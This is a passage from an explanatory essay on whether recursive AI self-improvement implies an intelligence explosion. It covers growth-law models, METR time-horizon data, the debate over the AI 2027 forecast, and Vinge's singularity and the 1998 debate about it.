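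Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same limit differently, by asking whether a small improvement in AI research ability grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. That depends on the ratio of how much the improvement boosts later research to how much harder it makes further progress. Burtsev compares this ratio to the reproduction number of an epidemic, and in Jones's equation the ratio equals r.

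If the ratio is R and a cycle takes time τ, the effect of a small improvement cannot grow faster than log(R)/τ. For a ratio of 1.386 and a three-month cycle, that is about 11% a month, or a doubling every 6.4 months. Hiring ten times as many researchers or buying ten times as many chips would speed up progress for a while, but it would not raise this limit unless it shortened the cycle or increased R.

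### How short could a round become?

Ord's case against an asymptote therefore depends on whether generation times have a minimum. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring them arbitrarily close to zero, and this seems right, since signals take time to cross a chip. But a minimum of a microsecond would stop growth from reaching infinity at a finite date without limiting it in practice. The practical limit depends on how short the important generations can become, and Ord has only rough figures for that.

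He estimates that the loops in AI development take from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Developing better methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, in seconds.

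According to Ord, the fastest loops cover too little of AI development to sustain an explosion. An AI system that kept redesigning its scaffold might find some improvements, but these would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. He expects continued self-improvement could shorten every loop by a substantial factor before reaching a step that needs a minimum amount of time. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

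The minimum length of a round matters a great deal. Suppose the first automated round takes four months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before until it reaches the minimum, and every round improves AI by 10%. AI would at first improve by about a third each year. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 40 months.

| Shortest possible round | When rounds reach it | Total gain by then | Gain in each later year |
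|---|---|---|---|
| one month | after 31 months | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| one week | after 38 months | 14-fold | 142-fold |
| one day | after 39.7 months | 80-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁵-fold |

None of these curves reaches infinity at a finite date. With a minimum doubling time of a month, growth settles at a pace people have already seen in AI software. With a minimum of a day, growth would still be so fast that some other limit would have to stop it within weeks.

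### Several loops at once

In reality, many loops run at once. While one team trains a new model, others improve the chips, the training data and the scaffold. Companies also overlap their training runs, so one that starts a six-month run every month can release a model every month. That makes progress smoother, but it doesn't shorten the generation time, because an improvement in today's model still takes six months to reach a model it helped build.

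Growth still can't reach infinity at a finite date when feedback loops overlap, as long as each loop takes some time. During any period shorter than the fastest loop, all the feedback comes from earlier versions, so the argument from the three-month delay still applies. Li and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional channel of feedback that acts instantly. No real channel acts instantly, but if a loop of a few seconds could sustain growth by itself, it would be close enough to instant to make the proof irrelevant in practice.

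Ord's case is weakest on whether fast loops could do so. He is probably right that they would run out of improvements if everything else stayed fixed, but each newly trained model might make new improvements to its scaffold possible, and the fast loop would find them within days. Progress would then come in bursts, and their frequency would depend on the slower loop. In that case, the relevant generation time is still months, though each generation brings more progress than pretraining alone would suggest. If faster loops can keep finding large improvements without a new pretraining run, the relevant time is much shorter.

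Combining loops can also start an acceleration that none of them could start alone. In an extension of his model, Burtsev considers several companies that learn from one another's advances. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, so its gains would fade in isolation. If each also benefits from the other's advances, with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1, and gains grow as they pass between the companies. Overlap therefore strengthens the case for super-exponential growth, but not the case for an asymptote.

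### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through four phases:

- *Human-speed exponential.* People do all the research, and AI improves at a steady percentage rate.
- *Super-exponential rise.* AI takes over more of the work and rounds become shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
- *Machine-speed exponential.* Rounds are as short as they can get, and growth settles at a new, much higher rate.
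- *Plateau.* AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

The growth rate eventually levels off, so the second phase is super-exponential only in shape. Ord still thinks a hyperbola or a similar curve might describe part of it well. The fit would fail towards the end of the phase, when the growth rate is rising more and more slowly.

The third phase is the most doubtful, because it assumes that every round improves AI by the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible but allows for other possibilities. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. In the model of Li and colleagues, the percentage gain per round stays constant in the long run only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, that gain keeps increasing, so growth would remain super-exponential even after rounds stopped getting shorter, until AI neared a ceiling. The minimum generation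 time removes the asymptote, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over r.

Ord suggests several possible causes for the final plateau. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose games in which its opponent has a winning position, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Physical resources are limited too. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and the volume an expanding civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

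Growth might stop long before that. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best way to use a given amount of computing. Training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge, especially skills that people find hard to put into words. The first self-improving systems may have weaknesses that prevent them from improving very far. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the result would be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

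Mathematically, a ceiling is a braking term that starts out negligible and grows with A. The usual equation for an S-curve is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, the second term slows growth by only 0.1%, but when A reaches K, it cancels the first term entirely. Ord applies the same correction to super-exponential growth by replacing kA with f(A), so that A stops rising at the level where f(A) equals K. If that level is many orders of magnitude above the start, a hyperbola could be wrong about the final weeks and right about most of the rise in capability.

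In Burtsev's model, the loop stops amplifying itself well before progress reaches the ceiling. He measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of present methods. In his reference case, research becomes harder in proportion to 2/(1 − x). If AI's contribution to research had a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number would start at 2.5 and fall to 1 when x reached 0.6. AI would keep improving after that point, but each cycle would bring a smaller gain than the last. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start the process again.

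### A decade of progress every year

According to the summary of his July 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin, Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. If progress would have followed A(t) with human researchers alone, it now follows A(10t), which is the same kind of curve. An exponential stays exponential and doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress.

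Ord expects much of the danger to come from that speed. AI safety research might not accelerate as much as research into AI capabilities, and company boards and governments would still need months to deliberate. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and might be impossible to catch.

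Some of the restrictions Ord mentions don't depend on the growth law. A limit on how much capability may increase in a month, or a mandatory pause when AI reaches a specified level, would apply equally to hyperbolic, double-exponential or fast exponential growth.

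## Can measurements tell exponential AI progress from something faster?

A regulator could limit the speed of AI progress without knowing its growth law, but would still need a scale to measure it on. The choice of scale can change which growth law the measurements appear to follow.

In chess, for example, Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore also exponential growth in the odds of winning, and Ord finds it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" better describes the progress of chess programs.

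General measures of AI are less useful here because researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. Most tests count the tasks a system can do, but Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, or what it can do divided by the data and computing it needed. Researchers could rank all AI systems in the same order and still disagree about how far apart they are, and the shape of the growth curve depends on those distances.

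### What a change of scale can hide

Suppose one researcher measures capability as A and another as the logarithm of A. The next table shows how the same progress looks to each, with t in years.

| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| exponential: exp(0.1t) | linear: 0.1t |
| super-exponential: exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) | slower than exponential: 0.1t + 0.05t² |
| double exponential: exp(exp(t)) | exponential: exp(t) |
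| hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | infinite at year 10 |

Taking logarithms removes the super-exponential growth in the second and third rows, but it can't remove a finite-time singularity. If A passes every limit before year 10, its logarithm does too, though more slowly. The logarithm of 10/(10 − t) rises by only 2.3 in the first nine years, yet it still becomes infinite at year 10. Ord concludes that researchers using different scales can disagree about whether growth is super-exponential, but not about whether it has an asymptote, as long as neither measure can grow without limit while the other stays finite.

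Some pairs of measures fail that condition. Suppose a program makes a mistake in 4% of its steps, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. It averages 25 steps per mistake at first, then 33, 50 and 100, and after four years it makes no mistakes. The number of steps per mistake after t years follows the hyperbola 100/(4 − t) to infinity, while the error rate falls in a straight line to zero. Ord uses a term from physics, *coordinate singularity*, for an infinity that appears on one scale and disappears on another. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations was of this kind.

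METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, behaves somewhat like the number of steps a model completes per mistake. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of computer task METR tests, at any length. A system with an infinite horizon might still be bad at creative work or at learning from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

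A system may not need to be perfect to have an infinite horizon. If it completed 60% of the tasks at every length, its horizon would be infinite by the usual 50% standard. Ord also doubts that growth in the horizon could drive an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures how long a task a system can handle, not how quickly the system works. A longer horizon doesn't by itself shorten the generation time.

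### Ten times the first doubling

Time horizons have nevertheless become central to the dispute over super-exponential growth. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolated them to estimate when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast supported the scenario *AI 2027*.

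Lifland and Jurkovic started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, 45% that it would grow super-exponentially, and 10% that it would grow more slowly than either. Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50%, super-exponential growth 40%, and slower growth 10%.

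Their main argument for super-exponential growth was that each doubling may be easier than the last. A person may need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also noted that horizons had recently doubled every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the whole record, but the faster rate rested on few data points.

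In the super-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time in months is then

S = 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ….

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 4.5 and S = 45. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. The time horizon follows a hyperbola with a growth exponent of about 1.15:

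H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

The next table compares this curve with steady doubling. It counts 2,000 working hours to a year and leaves out the forecast's other adjustments.

| Time horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.6 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 working months | 29 months | 45 months |
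| 1 working year | 34 months | 58 months |
| 10 working years | 37 months | 73 months |
| infinite | 45 months | never |

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half. Lifland's figure was ten years, because METR's tests are easier than real work. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the accelerating curve passes them less than eight months apart, compared with more than two years under steady doublings. Acceleration therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to how capable a superhuman coder must be.

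### Does the assumption set the date?

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal saw this insensitivity as a defect. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) gives the time until the horizon becomes infinite as T₀/α, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each later one shrinks. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. A model that started with a one-nanosecond horizon would still reach a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

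The forecasters let the first doubling time vary, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed α at 10%. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months if α is 10%, after 90 months if it is 5%, and after 30 months if it is 15%.

Past data can't settle which growth curve is right. When titotal fitted two super-exponential curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points, the difference in fit was negligible. In one, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last, and the time horizon became infinite by 2030. The other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

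The critique also challenges the reasons for expecting acceleration. Training data contain many more examples of short tasks than of long ones, so long tasks might be harder for AI to learn, not easier. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but the shorter delay makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. Their release dates are 18 months apart, so a real doubling time of four months looks like three. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

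The forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives their views as of early December 2025. They accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. One correction fixed a coding error in how they modelled AI's help with research, which delayed the median date by about nine months. These corrections, along with some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

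They replied to the nanosecond example that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, the doubling time should be much longer at a nanosecond than at 15 minutes, so lowering the starting horizon should shift the whole curve to a later date. This is a good answer to the example, but the forecast for 15 minutes still depends just as much on α.

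They also concluded that they should have given super-exponential growth more than 45%, although they agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for it. Their main reason, which METR's researchers had also given, was that an AI system able to do every task people can do, with at least 80% success, would have an infinite 80% time horizon. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date, which is impossible under exponential growth.

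According to titotal, an infinite horizon makes little sense because it would mean a task that takes a person an infinite amount of time. The forecasters say it requires only that AI match people at tasks of every length, not solve problems of unlimited difficulty. Their argument is sound under that definition, but it applies only to the end of the curve. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and then jump when AI acquires the last missing skills. The forecasters acknowledge this possibility but expect the acceleration to appear earlier.

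The revised model still requires a rate of acceleration, so Lifland estimated how much easier doublings become, without first checking what his answers implied. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% when he compared weeks with years. The forecasters chose a median of 8%, partly because 30% would fit the past badly. With an 8% reduction, the infinite series adds up to 12.5 times its first term, and with 30%, only 3.3 times. The forecasters called Lifland's estimates weak evidence, but they had little other evidence.

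### A faster horizon need not mean faster research

The forecasters use *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to measure progress towards the next doubling of the time horizon. Each doubling requires a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the one before. So even if effective compute grew exponentially at a constant rate, with no help from AI, the time horizon would grow super-exponentially and reach infinity.

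So a time horizon that bends upward wouldn't show that AI research had begun to speed itself up. The bend might only mean that long tasks share skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that short tasks use less. To find evidence of the feedback loop, researchers would have to measure effective compute, or something else that rises steadily when effective compute grows exponentially.

The forecast treats these two sources of acceleration separately. According to titotal, even its "exponential" case becomes super-exponential in calendar time, because the model adds a research speed-up from AI to every case.

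Acceleration may also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that super-exponential growth has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system that can recognise its own mistakes can keep correcting them, so its risk of failure no longer rises in proportion to the length of the task. On many other tasks, AI systems still make poor judgements and don't notice. The mechanism is plausible, but it suggests that a general time horizon will mix tasks on which progress follows different growth laws.

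### One bend or continuing acceleration?

A one-time increase in the growth rate and a continuing increase both look like acceleration for a while, but only a continuing increase keeps shortening the doubling time after the first change.

In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported results from a new set of tasks, with doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter doubling times could reflect either continuing acceleration or a single speed-up around 2024. Because the periods overlap and each later one leaves out more of the slow early years, a single speed-up would also give a shorter doubling time for each later starting date.

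*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reads the record as two trends, one with a doubling time of around seven months and a faster one, which began in 2024, with a doubling time of around 3.5 months. It suggests that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may have caused the change. METR's researchers had raised another possibility, that training models to act as agents gave a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

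Individual models don't show a smooth acceleration either. In METR's January table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Between their release dates, the horizon doubled about every six months, then every three, then every six again. Four models are a small selection, but they show how much a trend over a year or two can depend on which models it includes.

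The results also depend on the tasks and method used. METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and its new ones gave 131, although the models were mostly the same. That difference is almost as large as the difference between 131 and 89 days that some readers might take as a sign of acceleration. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

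By then the best models were close to the limit of the test. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and in the spring it could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. If the horizon had grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes with a constant 89-day doubling time, it would have reached 16 hours after 141 days. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, it would have taken 137 days, so the two growth laws would have differed by only four days at the 16-hour limit.

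The limit also lies below the range that matters most for the super-exponential argument. Lifland expects substantial acceleration only when horizons reach weeks or months, so measurements of horizons of only a few hours can't test that prediction.

Later estimates don't show doubling times continuing to shrink. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic also estimated about four months. These are longer than the earlier estimate of 89 days, but the methods and periods differ, so they don't establish a slowdown.

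METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends for 50% and 80% success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The trend on these tasks may therefore differ from the trend in useful work.

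Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it lacks the time horizon's 16-hour ceiling. AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the index to rise linearly when effective compute grows exponentially, much as an Elo rating does when a player's strength grows exponentially. A bend in the index would therefore be better evidence of faster research than a bend in the time horizon.

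The index is the clearest case of a single change of slope followed by steady growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. This is slightly above the trend, but a difference of two points in one model's score would account for it.

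Results from cyber tests look more like continuing acceleration. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models scored above the earlier trend. This could reflect a lasting rise in the growth rate or a single jump in ability, and only testing later models on the same tasks could show which. Cyber skills may also have improved faster than others, so the result is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

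In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked for an explosion in the AI companies' own charts and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Those results matter because a feedback loop in AI research needs systems that get better at AI research. Naam's reading contrasts with the companies' reports that AI is doing a fast-growing share of that research. But scores on a test can stay flat because the remaining tasks are still too hard, even while the systems improve at easier work. His reading is therefore evidence against an explosion that was already visible in 2026, but much weaker evidence against one that starts later.

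Together, the measurements support a faster exponential since 2024 better than they support continuing acceleration, but the early part of a slow super-exponential rise would look much the same.

### How many improvements would settle it?

Li and colleagues used their model, in which separate improvements arrive at random, to calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell two cases apart. In the first, the returns ratio r is 1, so improvements keep arriving at the same average rate and progress is exponential. In the second, r is about 1.39, as in the worked case that reaches infinity in 17 months, so each improvement makes the next one arrive slightly sooner on average.

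If each improvement makes software 1% better, it raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by only 0.39%. The waits between improvements are too irregular for anyone to detect such a small change from a single wait, but the changes compound, and by the hundredth improvement the rate is 47% higher. The observer has to decide between the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever is true.

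| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give more warning, because many arrive before the software has become much better. Software is only 3.6 times as good as at the start after 130 improvements of 1%, but 512 times as good after nine doublings, when improvements already arrive more than ten times as fast as at the start. Someone who waited for statistical proof in the doubling case would have less than two months left on average.

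When the acceleration is slight, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = 3.19/ℓ^(2/3),

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. For 1% improvements ℓ is 0.0039, which gives about 130. The power of two-thirds arises because the rate moves further from its starting value with every improvement, so evidence accumulates in proportion to ℓ²n³. If the acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer needs only four times as many improvements.

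A real observer would have a harder task than the one in the calculation, who sees every improvement when it happens and knows the original rate and the exact strength of the possible acceleration. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown, no fixed number would be enough, because some accelerations would always be too weak to distinguish from steady growth.

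The ideal observer also knows that any acceleration began with the first improvement, but in practice it might begin at an unknown date, after years of steady progress. And the observer decides only once. Someone who repeated the test after every improvement would have many chances to raise a false alarm, so they would need a stricter standard.

Even defining a single improvement is hard. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results, and a day later three manuscripts were withdrawn because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, and some might still turn out to be wrong.

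The formula also shows roughly how many doublings of the time horizon it would take to test the assumption in *AI 2027*. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, ℓ is 0.105, and the observer needs about 15 doublings, assuming they arrive as irregularly as the improvements in the model. The rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is only about eight doublings. Fifteen doublings from 3.5 minutes would take the horizon to nearly a working year, far beyond anything METR can now measure.

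Even a clear result would describe only the period observed. Ord points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the speed of progress at every future level of capability, so slow progress now could be followed by much faster progress, or fast progress by much slower. A measured growth exponent above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is proof. Ord also suggests tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how much companies shorten their generation times.

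## Does faster growth make the future impossible to foresee?

Faster growth does not by itself make the future impossible to foresee. Anyone who knows the formula of a steep curve can extrapolate it as easily as a gentle one. Vinge expected a prediction horizon, his sense of the "wall", because he thought the decisions that shape the world would pass to minds that people could not predict.

### Minds that outthink the forecaster

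In his 1993 paper, Vinge reaches this conclusion through a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution in the real world. People can simulate the alternatives in their heads instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

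Speed alone wouldn't make the future impossible to foresee. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would also think in ways that no human mind can at any speed. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. He based his guesses about the future on strongly superhuman minds, which might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. He suggests that even good and evil might not apply to them, because those ideas depend on minds being separate and lasting.

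To predict what someone will do, a forecaster has to work out which options that person sees and which one they will choose. A more intelligent agent sees options that never occur to the forecaster, so once such agents shape events, forecasts that depend on their choices become unreliable. This argument does not depend on how fast anything grows. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) said that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

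Some forecasts don't depend on knowing an agent's choices in detail, which weakens the second step. A chess beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win.

### Steep curves and strange minds

In 1998 Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion then ran for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technology.

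In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan describes how the future could become impossible to foresee even without fast growth. If people dissolved into a shared pool of thinking abilities, a science-fiction writer might be unable to imagine any story set among them, while an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Sandberg's model has a similar result, because machine intelligence that rises in a straight line would still pass human intelligence eventually.

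Growth can also be fast without making the future impossible to foresee. The population formula of von Foerster and colleagues was a hyperbola, yet its figure for 1980, twenty years after publication, was only about 11% too low. Models of automated research are an even clearer example. Their hyperbolic growth comes from a rising number of AI researchers, each only as able as a person, so it requires nothing beyond weak superhumanity. In the 1998 debate, Vinge made much the same point about uploads, which are software copies of human brains. He said faster uploads would seem superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves".

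Faster growth reduces how many years ahead people can foresee. Suppose forecasters can foresee the next five doublings of technology. If each doubling takes two years, they can see ten years ahead, but if each takes two months, they can see only ten months ahead. Vinge thought he had noticed something like this in his own trade. In the mid-1960s a new idea seemed to take decades to become familiar, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In the example, forecasters can still foresee five doublings however fast growth becomes, but Vinge's argument implies a point after which they might not foresee even one.

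Michael Lorrey, another participant in the debate, objected that no such point exists for people who improve along with their technology. He argued that they see further as their intelligence rises, so the singularity is always ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it as a horizon. He preferred "singularity" because the change might be as large as that from an embryo to a child, and he doubted that the same person would still be there to look back. Whether the future becomes impossible to foresee therefore depends partly on the observer, and people who stay as they are have the most reason to expect that it will.

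In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, a forum he founded, links them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

The first school's basic claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which make prediction possible. This conflicts with the Event Horizon unless the two apply to different things. We might correctly predict the computing power of 2060 from Kurzweil's curve and still know almost nothing about what machines would do with it. The Intelligence Explosion is a claim about a feedback loop, which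 the earlier models showed can die out, grow exponentially or run away. Only the first school starts from a growth curve, and it is also the most confident about forecasting.

### What might stay predictable

Several of the commenters thought Vinge had overstated how far the singularity would limit foresight. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later republished eight of the comments, including those by Bostrom, Hanson, the philosopher Max More and the physicist Michael Nielsen.

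Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that superintelligence will arrive, that progress will become nearly vertical, and that nobody can know what comes afterwards. He doubted the third claim even if the first two were true. Anyone who believed the third claim would have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Most importantly, people would build the first superintelligences and could influence their goals. A very capable agent tends to get what it wants, so someone who knew its goals would know roughly where the world was heading. He called this the "track hypothesis", because each plausible set of goals leads along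 its own track to a particular end state.

A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves, and the hypothesis applies the same reasoning to the whole future. This requires knowing the goals, and Bostrom assumes that the builders make no serious mistake in setting them. He also admits that even a known goal may not reveal much, because people may be unable to work out which arrangement of matter best achieves it.

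Nielsen argued that a forecast is useful if it shows that some futures are more probable than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics already rules out many futures. Signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a result that followed from principles known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve one problem, Succinct Circuit Value. More intelligence wouldn't remove any of these limits. But Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, the subjects most people would want to know about.

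Vinge had written that people might understand their successors no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish can't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people gained that ability with language. He added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall. Sullivan likewise thought that a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything a superhuman mind did.

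Even if both are right, they have shown only that people could understand such a mind's inventions after someone explained them. Predicting those inventions is harder. Many students now learn quantum mechanics, but nobody in 1800 could have predicted it.

In a post, Hal Finney answered the animal comparison by taking it literally. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its instinct to avoid large animals works quite well on them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans. People might similarly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. This is a fair argument that people wouldn't be totally ignorant of what was coming, but it is only partly reassuring. A cockroach's instincts can't warn it of a new insecticide, and the rare events people most need to foresee might be of that kind.

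Max More expected economic constraints to keep change gradual. A superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". His objection is more about speed than foresight, since gradual change can still lead to an outcome nobody expected.

Vinge conceded a good deal when he answered in the 1998 posts. He claimed only that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly bring superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then become qualitatively less understandable than before. He added that he enjoyed speculating about the later world, though he had no business doing so. "Less understandable" is much easier to defend than "unknowable", and most of the objections don't apply to the weaker claim.

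Hanson was frustrated that so little was left to argue about, since "singularity", as he now read Vinge, seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes. In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, a post from the same debate, he had already accepted that we may be unable to envision the world of descendants who keep improving their technology for a billion years. The claim he called radical was that superhuman AI would appear within a few decades and transform itself within a few years after that. The two men therefore disagreed more about when foresight runs out than about whether it does, and the timing depends on how fast technology grows.

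### Hours or years

In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a *soft takeoff*, in which the transition takes years and people may still argue afterwards about when it began and ended, from a *hard takeoff*, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He counted Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts as soft. In 1998 he had rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. His second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would happen because programmers would never learn to manage complex software, though he called such betting "really foolish".

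A hard takeoff in this sense would require a sudden jump in ability, which a smooth growth law doesn't contain. Vinge compares its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and one of his examples is an innocent experiment with an unexpected side effect. On the worked curve that reaches infinity in 17 months, software is already about 220,000 times as efficient as it was at the start when the last 100 hours begin, and its efficiency is doubling roughly once a day. Anyone measuring it would have had more than a year of warning.

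Vinge found reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, because nobody could plan for a hard takeoff. He favoured technology that improves people's own thinking, to make a soft takeoff more likely. Such technology might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up, much as Lorrey imagined.

### A date that stays uncertain

Someone who knew exactly what an explosion would bring still might not know when to expect it. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements to AI software arrive at random, so even someone who knew every number in the model could not be certain when it would reach infinity.

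As that date approaches, the forecast improves in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. After each software improvement, the process repeats in the same way but faster. The next table uses the worked case, in which the returns ratio r is about 1.39 and each improvement doubles software efficiency.

| Doublings so far | Average wait for the next doubling | Average time left until infinity | 90% range |
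|---|---|---|---|
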